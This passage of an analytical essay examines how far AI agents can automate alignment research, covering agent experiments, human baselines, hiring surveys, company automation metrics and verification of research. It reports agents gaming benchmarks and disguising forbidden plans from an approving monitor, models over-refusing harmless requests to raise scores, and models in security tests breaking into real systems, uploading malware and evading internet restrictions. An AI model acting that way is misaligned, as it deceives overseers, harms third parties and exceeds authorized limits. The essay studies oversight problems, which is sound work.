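The researchers repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each working on a different benchmark. Together the teams proposed 1,188 methods, and each team improved its score on its own benchmark. On tests the teams had not seen, the winning methods changed the average result by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the three benchmarks also rewarded indiscriminate refusal. On that benchmark, methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1 percent of the gap, compared with 28.6 percent for the methods they accepted.

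These runs had plenty of labor, but it produced little of lasting use because its target was too narrow. People had built the broader benchmark sets for the main experiment. They read about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark to check that the labels were right and that the questions provoked the failure. The value of the agents' work depended on this human effort, which took little time compared with thousands of agent-hours.

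On sycophancy, agents that could use only supervised fine-tuning, as in A3, closed at most 6 percent of the gap, however they chose the data. When they could also use a training term that keeps the model's answers close to those of a reference copy of itself, the figure rose to 18.7 percent. With no restrictions, it was 26.4 percent. Each condition was run only once, on one small model and with different benchmarks from A3's, but the results suggest that freedom to choose the method helped more than freedom to choose the data.

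### Attempts to cheat

An AI monitor read the full record of every attempt, including the agents' written reasoning, and flagged suspicious ones for Claude Opus 4.8 to review. Claude confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In 10 the agent built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in 8 it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approved methods. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

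The low rate is encouraging after the April experiment, but it includes only the cheating the monitor caught. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor found most of it, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A later model that pursued a high score more aggressively, or wrote down less of its reasoning, could be much harder to catch.

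### Comparison with 28 researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven of the ten failures. Each participant had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method under the same rules as the agents. They could use AI assistants to find papers and help with the writing, but the idea had to be their own. A second expert reviewed each proposal. The research team then implemented it and trained the model three times with different random starting values.

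The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, they took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea.

The participants never saw a result and could not revise their ideas. This was a severe handicap because the score was a geometric mean, which gives a proposal zero if there is a single benchmark it doesn't improve. An agent that scored zero could see its score and try again. Training and scoring a method took up to about an hour, so five agents could probably test around 30 methods in 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues therefore say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

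The kind of luck that affected the April experiment also biases the agents' scores upward, because each winner is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Suppose that 150 methods all truly close 50 percent of the gap, and that random error in each score has a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest score will then be about 61 percent on average, although that method is no better than the rest. The human researchers had only about four ideas per failure. If they averaged the three training runs for each idea, and every idea also truly closed 50 percent of the gap, their highest score would be only about 52 percent on average. The real bias is probably smaller, since some methods really are better and the winner is likely to be one of them. This bias doesn't affect the finding that the methods work, which was checked with held-out tests, but it does affect the comparison with people, which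 used the benchmarks the agents were optimizing.

Anthropic's summary of the study reports that on deception the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, averaged over several runs, while ideas from six researchers closed 20 percent on average. This compares the best method from each agent run with a typical human idea. The summary also reports that the agents' best deception method was only 20 percent ahead of the best human proposal, which implies that this proposal closed roughly 60 to 70 percent of the gap without any trials. Both methods were based on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure. One very good human idea came close to the result of more than 150 attempts, so research taste still had considerable value here.

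The agents' clearest advantage is price. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the researchers received $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, and a single human idea could cost up to $1,200. Neither figure includes the chips for training. A laboratory that already has benchmarks and spare chips can easily justify running the agents, even if a person with the same chance to experiment would have found better methods.

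### Human ideas as starting points

Chen and colleagues next tested whether agents do better when given a human idea. They ran 30 new teams, each starting from one of the human ideas, and compared them with 30 teams that chose their own direction. Teams given an idea had to implement it faithfully first, but could then improve it or eventually abandon it. The two groups reached similar scores.

On jailbreaks, the researchers also gave each of the five agents in a team a different human idea. These teams tried a wider range of methods at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts, and by the second half of the run nearly all methods came from one family. Teams without any human idea finished slightly ahead, though the difference was within the noise.

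This looks like the opposite of the April experiment, where a few short prompts about direction made a large difference. The reason may be that known failures have a large literature, which the librarian agents had already summarized for everyone. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods used one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues point out that their test doesn't show whether human ideas help, because both groups of teams used human ideas from published papers. In a separate test without internet access, agents with the literature survey closed 29.4 percent of the sycophancy gap, compared with 20.7 percent without it. Each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs varied by more than this difference.

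The result is also weak evidence about human direction in general. Before any agent started, people had decided which ten failures mattered, which models to repair, which benchmarks would measure each failure, how to combine the scores, and how much harm to general ability was acceptable. The agents were then free to choose among training methods. The seeding test shows that one more human suggestion about the method adds little at that stage, while the single-benchmark runs show that a poor choice at the earlier stage can make nearly all the agents' work useless. Both findings fit the division of labor that Chen and colleagues propose, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what they find.

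Requiring more originality did not reliably improve results either. When the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered surprising, the winning method did much better in the power-seeking audits but worse in the sycophancy audits.

### Larger models

In two further runs, twelve agents worked for a week on all ten categories of a combined safety audit at once, on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each agent had eight chips, so a run took about 16,000 chip-hours, compared with about 75 for 150 half-hour training runs in the main experiment. The average audit rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one.

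Both runs stopped improving before the week was over. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the winning submission arrived 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 submissions improved on it. The agents could have scored higher by making the models refuse more requests, but the researchers rejected models that refused harmless requests more often than the original did. These excess refusals were a factor in 69 of the 73 rejections on the smaller model. More agents working in the same way would presumably have faced the same trade-off. Chen and colleagues suspect that a method that avoids it may exist, but finding one would take a better idea. Otherwise, raising the scores further would mean accepting more refusals, which requires a decision about how helpful the model should be.

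They also tried a small version of the chain in which each AI system aligns a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable according to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The agent could create only training data, not new training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution closed 65 percent of the gap on the safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. This is stronger evidence that agents can be useful on a commercial model than the result of the April experiment, in which a method developed on small models brought no measurable gain.

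The winning dataset had about 2,400 examples, which Anthropic calls "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its production procedure. That comparison overstates the agent's efficiency. The early version had already had some training on alignment-relevant data, so the 2,400 examples were not solely responsible for the result. The agent also optimized for the audit that produced the 65 percent, whereas a company's full alignment training has to cover much more than ten failures.

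### Two titles for one study

Anthropic published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, while the preprint replaces "Reliably" with a restriction to "Well-characterized" failures. The main results are the same, but the preprint words several claims more carefully:

- In Anthropic's PDF, Chen and colleagues write that the agents improved safety "while preserving general capability". The preprint has "largely preserving", which fits the drops in instruction-following better.
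- The preprint's abstract describes the human proposals as "one-shot methods", so readers learn at once that the participants could not iterate. Anthropic's abstract leaves this out.
- Anthropic's version has "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decide whether a fix works. The preprint refers to benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance. This is more accurate, because people chose the benchmarks and AI models judged many of the answers.

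Anthropic's web edition by Chen and colleagues makes a claim of intermediate strength, with "largely preserving" in its summary and "preserving" elsewhere. Anthropic's news summary makes the strongest claim, that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

The preprint has the better title, because the agents reliably raised the score on all ten failures, but the best sycophancy method still left about three quarters of the gap open. The title also includes the condition that everything else depends on. "Well-characterized" means that somebody must already know about a failure and have a way to measure it.

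Chen and colleagues don't claim that their results extend to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise, where Bowkis and colleagues expect the most serious errors. Their benchmarks and audits are proxies for behavior in real use, and they didn't test whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which companies commonly use to make models more capable. They checked general ability in only three areas. People also have to curate benchmarks again as models improve and old questions become too easy. Researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better than the 28 participants.

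They expect three problems to grow as agents take on more of this work. Some failures will be too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for them, so the agents will have nothing to optimize. Others may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and an agent that needs days to test each idea can't try hundreds of them. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. A more determined agent might also manipulate the evaluation itself. They propose reducing the first two problems with AI systems that predict which failures a new model will have and which fixes are worth a long test. Those predictions would have to be accurate before there was much data to check them against.

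## What researchers and laboratories report about their own work

In both of Anthropic's experiments, people chose the problem and built the scoring method before any agent started work. Alignment teams spend much of their time on this stage, where no score measures what they lack. The evidence about it is weaker and comes from interviews with people who hire for safety teams, figures that AI companies publish about themselves, and the companies' accounts of what went wrong in 2026.

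### Whom safety teams want to hire

MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, has interviewed the field's employers twice. In the first study, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues sorted researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda. Connectors develop new agendas by linking theory with experiments. Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most by managing people and projects.

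The 31 interviews took place in the winter and spring of 2024. Safety teams at the largest AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators, because they had a large backlog of experiments to run. Small organizations wanted Iterators too, and most had little use for a second Connector because they existed to pursue one Connector's idea. So the people running these teams thought they had too few staff to carry out their research, which is roughly what OpenAI's plan had assumed.

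However, part of the companies' backlog was questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments, and fast coders can't clear those on their own. The low demand for Connectors doesn't show that good ideas were plentiful either. One interviewee complained that many of the "idea guys" in the field had poor ideas, and most organizations would have made an exception for someone with a strong record. A research lead who already has an agenda naturally looks for people to carry it out, whether or not the agenda is right. A hiring survey is also poorly suited to finding shortages of anything other than people, such as the shortage of chips that members of OpenAI's Superalignment team were complaining about in the same months.

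By the last quarter of 2025, when MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, the main complaint had become a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each senior person can mentor only a few juniors before the quality suffers, so organizations with money to spend still turned promising people away and hired only those who needed little supervision. A few larger organizations could have absorbed more people, but internal rules on headcount stopped them.

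When supervisors are scarce, AI agents increase the number of projects a laboratory can run only if each project needs less supervision. Suppose a senior researcher has 20 hours a week for supervision and each junior's project takes four of them, so five projects can run at once. If the laboratory replaces the juniors with agents whose projects also take four hours each, it can still run only five, however many agents it can afford. If each agent's project takes one hour, it can run 20.

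Whether agents need less attention seems to depend on who uses them. MATS's interviewees said that experienced engineers notice and correct bad design in AI-written code, while juniors often accept it and build tangled code that somebody later has to rewrite. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. Most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over running experiments day to day. They found research taste the hardest skill to develop, and some said that a three-month fellowship is too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

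These are reported opinions from small samples. MATS calls its second study a synthesis of impressions, and when a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, the author replied that MATS had not formally checked. Companies still wanted Iterators in late 2025, although they said AI would largely replace those skills in a few years. MATS also trains researchers and places them in jobs, so it benefits if employers believe that people are the scarce input. Its own staff stress different needs. Ryan Kidd of MATS, for example, told the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest gains in building the field would come from recruiting Amplifiers.

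### The argument that good questions are scarcer than execution

David Demitri Africa, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a more detailed version of the same view in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* He wrote the note in March 2026 to help his team decide whom to hire and fund. He argues that the main bottlenecks in alignment research are formalization (turning a vague worry into a question precise enough to study) and strategic judgment.

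Africa expects AI to automate a task early if people can specify the task well and verify the output with little effort. It also helps if feedback comes quickly, training data is plentiful, and the task draws on few fields. He finds that alignment tasks fall into four groups by these criteria.

| Kind of work | Example | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Running a set of benchmarks on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
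| Open-ended technical work in one field | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Improving quickly, probably more slowly in theory than in experiments |
| Formalization | Defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps twice as fast with AI as a brainstorming partner, but no large jump within 18 months |
| Strategic judgment | Deciding which research directions deserve the effort | The last kind of work to be automated |

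His most direct evidence is that researchers on three of his team's five research agendas explicitly said they had not found the right precise questions. Researchers in that position gain little from agents that can run any experiment they are given.

Africa also gives a second-hand account of Google DeepMind's work on debate, a form of scalable oversight in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a judge can find the truth more easily. He says the work moved slowly even though the team was very strong and had access to automation. The AI juries tended to make the same mistakes as each other, and the team had to create datasets and benchmarks before it could measure improvement. People at the company also suggested that evaluating alignment might be fundamentally harder than achieving it. The account does not establish how much of its own safety research Google DeepMind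 has automated.

Africa acknowledges gaps in his case. He calls the quantitative evidence on formalization "thin", and his evidence on strategic judgment is mostly that nobody has claimed to automate it. The views he collected also conflict. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that capable executors were a key labor shortage, but that the main bottleneck was poor taste about what to pursue. Another person thought that AI systems might have better opinions than people about research directions by the end of 2026, a view Africa considered highly speculative.

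In March, the best model solved 37.5 percent of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics questions, and Africa cited this as a sign of how far AI had progressed at open-ended technical work. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 percent on a corrected version by September. Difficult technical work was therefore becoming automatable faster than the March figure suggested. The result is much weaker evidence of progress in automating formalization, because people had already stated each problem precisely and knew how to check the answer.

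Africa names two developments that could overturn his conclusion. AI may be able to reproduce taste by searching through many possibilities, which is close to what Wen and colleagues suggest. Or researchers may find better ways to check claims about alignment, which would make formalization much more like the technical work that AI already does well. He also notes that strategic judgment will matter less if people can build a convincing safety case from several independent lines of evidence, as Carlsmith hopes.

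Africa advises funders to stop paying people to implement experiments and to invest in researchers with good taste. This makes sense for salaries, but automated execution still needs compute, and a team with no engineers and no chips would get little from excellent questions. Africa reports that one group at Anthropic was spending millions more on compute for safety research.

### Company measures of automated research

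In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI. Raj describes the scale's levels in *AI is now building AI*. At AL0, AI plays no part in a task. At AL3, AI does large parts of the task under close human direction. At AL4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" at this level. At AL5, no person is involved.

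Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and no area Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company worked from internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic's own models rated the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and that other laboratories have no standard method for producing comparable numbers.

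The index records who does the work, but it doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done or whether the results are good. Anthropic was more cautious about speed, judging in an August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). If that is right, a typical project still takes more than half as long as it would without AI, although AI now takes part in more than 90 percent of the work.

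Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, presented evidence from inside the company about how AI was speeding up AI development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company found that human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code, an example of Amdahl's law. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* says the report also identified research taste as the gap that keeps people involved.

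The company's judgment that research is less than twice as fast contrasts with its engineers' reports of a fourfold speed-up, which Cunningham and colleagues used in their estimate. Both may be accurate, because an engineer can write code four times as fast while the company as a whole gains much less. But the engineers may also be overestimating. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, cites research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

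Anthropic's monitoring figures give an idea of how much AI labor the company uses and how little human attention that labor gets. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week. AI sorted these further, and roughly 50, or about one in 2,000, went to a person.

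Neither the automation index nor the estimate of speed separates safety research from other AI research. Anthropic's closest figures are for compute use during one week in July 2026, when safety work used about 6 percent of the compute for all AI research and development and about 12 percent of the compute for the AI-driven part. Business Today adds that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, and that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on chips. The higher share for AI-driven work might mean that safety teams delegate more to agents, or that other teams use more of their compute on large training runs. Both figures measure compute use, so they don't show whether safety research is progressing faster.

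In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI kept its target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its definitions of the two systems are not specific to alignment.

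Independent researchers noticed this gap before the companies published their figures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warned that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and proposed new metrics to track this. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also calls the existing evidence insufficient and says the public depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Without a separate measure for safety, Anthropic's 26 percent is compatible with either rapid automation of alignment research or very little.

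### Following the work past the first stage

Researchers outside the AI companies have measured what happens to AI-assisted work after an agent finishes the coding. The study closest to alignment is by Kirgis and colleagues. Agents did all the engineering on two open-ended research questions, but the original researchers rejected the resulting papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. Africa helped set up that test and graded the result.

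The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration. It tried the first of its three methods, saw some positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent, which was working on how to detect when a model's data has changed, considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It spent the remaining 110 hours defending the claim that no such detector could exist.

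Both human reviewers thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. But the agents lacked the judgment to tell whether a failed test had refuted an idea or had just been a bad test. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The agents did produce some minor findings that interested the reviewers, for instance that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misaligned more broadly.

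Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their coauthors what they expected. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The coauthors gave a paper a median 30 percent chance of earning at least a weak acceptance. People who work on AI research and policy thus underestimated the agents' engineering, and could be underestimating how soon the agents' judgment will improve.

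The sample was small, and the team's earlier views may have biased the work. The team discloses that some core members are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, and Africa had argued a few months earlier that judgment is the scarce input. The team also could not test what was then Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited that model's ability to do frontier AI research.

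*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In the researchers' preferred comparison, which removes trends that affected everyone, AI use was associated with about 1.46 times as many pull requests.

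The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people who reviewed them grew only 1.5 times. The table shows how review changed. The figures in its last column are approximate because they combine each change in share with the growth in the total.

| Type of review | Share of pull requests at the start | Share at the end | Growth in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% | 2.4x |
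| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 1.7x |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% | 14x |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 9x |

The number of human reviews with comments grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers, so careful human checking still depended on how many people did it. The company still reached its target, but it handed much of the review to AI, and reviewers approved far more changes without comment. Limited review capacity holds back output only if an organization keeps the same standard of review.

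The lower standard may have been good enough for this company. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. He and colleagues consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures can miss defects and code that will be hard to maintain. As output grew, spending on the main AI tool rose more than tenfold per pull request.

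In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, from code changes to software releases. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers saved 180 percent more code changes, but they worked on 50 percent more projects and made only 30 percent more software releases. In four app stores, the number of new apps rose, but their total use in the first three months did not.

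Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human work later in the process, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and that work. This is lower than any value economists have seriously proposed for labor and compute in AI research, except the estimate near zero. In the simple production function with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.25 would keep output below 1.26 times its starting level, no matter how much AI labor a team added. Their model has several stages, so the 1.26 limit is only an illustration.

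This software evidence applies to the engineering in alignment research, where the coding gains are probably real. It is less informative about later stages, because a software release may wait for customers, marketing or a product schedule, none of which delays a research finding. Apps also compete for users' limited time. In these respects, alignment research could turn more of its extra code into results than the software industry does.

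Alignment research is harder to check than software. A software company can review changes lightly and fix mistakes later, because tests and user complaints reveal them, but an alignment team usually gets no such early warning. The company that He and colleagues studied got around its review bottleneck by accepting nine times as many changes that no person had reviewed. An alignment team under pressure could likewise accept safety evidence that no person had checked, and its output would look just as impressive.

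### Security incidents and pauses

Anthropic disclosed four incidents from 2026 in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public repository from which most Python programmers install packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

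The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic's researchers reran the episode with edited evidence and found that the model continued its attack even when it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. It stopped only when they made it unmistakable that it was not in a simulation. The researchers concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and that it pursued its task recklessly.

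Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults, but its audits before release did not reveal how severe they were. It had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Once somebody had thought of that exercise, Anthropic could build it and run it on several models. It had lacked the idea of testing this situation, and coming up with that idea is much closer to Africa's formalization than to execution. More agents working on the existing tests would probably not have found the problem, though agents assigned to invent strange new situations might have.

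AI labor was much more useful after the event. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, a job far too large for people. The search found no further incidents of similar severity. But the AI labor was not fully reliable, since an earlier search that relied on AI agents had missed a set of transcripts, including the one with the fourth incident.

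One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A thousand copies of this monitor would presumably have reached the same conclusion. Other defenses, including monitors that block actions as they happen, caught the behavior in Anthropic's tests. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic thinks changes in training are responsible, but it found no single root cause.

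The company's priorities also played a part. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended, and isolating them is ordinary security engineering. At the end of August it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This suggests that the company had enough skilled people but too few where they were needed, and that management could correct the shortage by reassigning them. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work and still wanted 150 more people for the job, perhaps because somebody has to direct the agents and check what they do.

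OpenAI also had trouble with detection. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not determine that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after this discovery.

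In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards. In both pauses, executives gave up development time to get safer conditions, using authority that the Superalignment team never had. OpenAI's public statements don't make clear whether it lacked the staff to build the safeguards earlier or had given them a low priority. The pauses show that a company can change its priorities within days when it has to explain a serious incident.

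With GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, OpenAI found the fault before the public release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorized to do in internal tests, and that the company shelved the release it had planned for October. OpenAI did not have a sufficiently reliable fix in time.

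Automated labor should help most with problems like this one, because the fault is known and OpenAI already had tests that revealed it. OpenAI had announced its automated research intern only a few weeks earlier. The delay is weak evidence against the usefulness of such systems, because OpenAI has not published how much it used them on the problem, and a few weeks may be too short to train and test a fix.

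## Whether people can check automated alignment research

OpenAI found a fault in GPT-6.1 Astra through its own tests. Much alignment research has no such test, so someone has to read it and decide whether it is right. If that takes people nearly as long as doing the research themselves, agents can't speed up the research much. If people often decide wrongly, more research could even make a company less safe by giving it more reasons to trust a model that it shouldn't.

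Leike's plan depends on alignment research being easier to evaluate than to produce. He told Filan in 2023 that evaluation might still be hard, but that recognizing a good idea backed by good experiments is much easier than coming up with one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, he gave this as a reason to expect a lot from automation.

### Tests with planted flaws

Leike also had a way to test how reliably people can evaluate work with help from AI. People often overlook bugs when they read code, but if an AI system writes a critique that points to a bug, they only have to confirm that it is there. To measure how much this helps, researchers would run a randomized trial:

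1. They take a piece of work, such as a program, and make a second version with a subtle flaw that people will find hard to spot.
2. They pick one of the two versions at random and show it to a reviewer, with or without AI assistance.
3. They ask the reviewer whether the work has a flaw, and compare how often assisted and unassisted reviewers find it.

The researchers know which version they damaged, so they don't need experts to agree about the original. Leike preferred this method to experiments in which experts check whether an AI system has misled non-experts, because alignment experts disagree about so much and their time is expensive. He had also seen some early trials in which people who couldn't code used an AI assistant to look for problems in programs but didn't know what to ask it.

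Researchers can use the same material to test whether the assistant reports the flaws it can detect. They train one copy of the model to tell flawed versions from intact ones, and ask another copy to write critiques. Suppose the first copy picks out the flawed version 90 percent of the time, but the critiques mention the flaw only 60 percent of the time. The difference, 30 percentage points, is called the discriminator-critique gap. A large gap means that the critiques leave out many flaws the model can detect.

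Filan worried that this kind of training could reinforce its own mistakes. If people reward critiques that merely sound good, they get an assistant that helps them find things that sound like flaws, then use it to train the next assistant. Leike agreed that whether this happens was one of the main things to find out. He proposed deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing how much effort it took to get it past the reviewers.

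Planted flaws have other limits. When a reviewer names a specific flaw, someone can check whether it is there, but a reviewer who reports no flaws may have missed some. The trial estimates how often reviewers miss flaws, though only for the kinds that somebody thought to plant. A flaw that the model can't detect at all also doesn't widen the gap, because neither copy notices it.

### Delegating work that one cannot judge

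In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), John Wentworth doubts that people can delegate research they don't understand. He compares them to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them drawn in green ink. The expert can't get her to see that this is impossible. Wentworth expects that people who delegate alignment to AI likewise won't know what they need, what to ask or what is possible. He thinks this ignorance will be the main bottleneck, and that making the AI a better expert won't fix it.

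In Wentworth's example, somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. The model only predicts what text would usually follow such a question. A colleague studies the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer. Nobody notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth chose a crude mistake so that readers could see it, and he expects the real ones to be subtler. People can't learn by trial and error from failures they don't notice.

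Jonathan Paulson objected in the comments that this argument proves too much, because firms routinely delegate work that their leaders could not do themselves. Tim Cook could not design an iPhone by himself, and the head of Boeing could not design an airliner. In his view, AI engineers could treat an idea from an AI system like a paper from another laboratory, which may be wrong or even malicious but may also be valuable.

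Wentworth replied that the person in charge needs to be able to do any single piece of the work, but not all of it. He guessed that Steve Jobs could have done any piece of the work on the iPhone, and that Boeing's planes are probably far worse than they could be because nobody there can do the same for a plane. The claim about Boeing is hard to test, since nobody knows how good a plane could be. He made a better point about medicine, where patients are easy to fool but other doctors have some idea of which treatments should work.

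A commenter called DirectedEvolution argued that people can delegate work they don't understand as long as they can verify the result, and Wentworth mostly accepted this. Moon rockets and the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 were hard to develop, but anybody could see that the astronauts had landed and come home, and an ordinary clinical trial could show that the vaccines worked. Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine at any price, because nobody in his time had a standard way to tell whether a medicine was effective. DirectedEvolution and Wentworth agreed that nobody yet has a reliable way to verify a solution to alignment.

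The example of firms is therefore a good argument for delegating the parts of alignment research that have a trustworthy test, but a weak one for delegating the rest. A later reviewer of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* is more hopeful about the rest. The reviewer thinks that understanding an idea is generally easier than inventing it, because otherwise someone who had solved alignment would be no more likely to convince others than someone with a wrong solution. But the reviewer also fears that a reckless laboratory could ask its AI for advice on alignment and then follow a reckless plan.

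Wentworth advises people who hope to delegate alignment to learn more about its hard parts themselves, and he thinks even partial knowledge helps. If he is right, human understanding is the scarce input, and AI labor can relieve that shortage only to the extent that people learn from what the agents produce.

### What a check lets through

Even a fairly good check can approve mostly bad work when good work is rare. Suppose agents propose 1,000 alignment methods, of which 20 are sound, and a check approves 90 percent of the sound methods and 5 percent of the unsound ones. It would approve 18 sound methods and 49 unsound ones, so only about 27 percent of the approved methods would be sound.

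The table shows what happens when the volume of research or the quality of the check changes.

| Change to the example | Sound methods approved | Unsound methods approved | Share of approved methods that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 10x as many methods, same share sound | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 10x as many methods, only twice as many sound | 36 | 498 | 7% |
| 10x as many methods, and hurried reviewers approve 10% of unsound ones | 180 | 980 | 16% |
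| Check approves every sound method | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| Check approves only 1% of unsound methods | 18 | 10 | 65% |
| Second check by an independent reviewer | 16 | 2 | 87% |
| Second check by a reviewer who misses half of what the first one missed | 16 | 25 | 40% |

A larger volume of research makes approval less trustworthy if quality falls or reviewers rush. The most important measure is how often unsound work passes review, which can be estimated using Leike's method of planting flaws.

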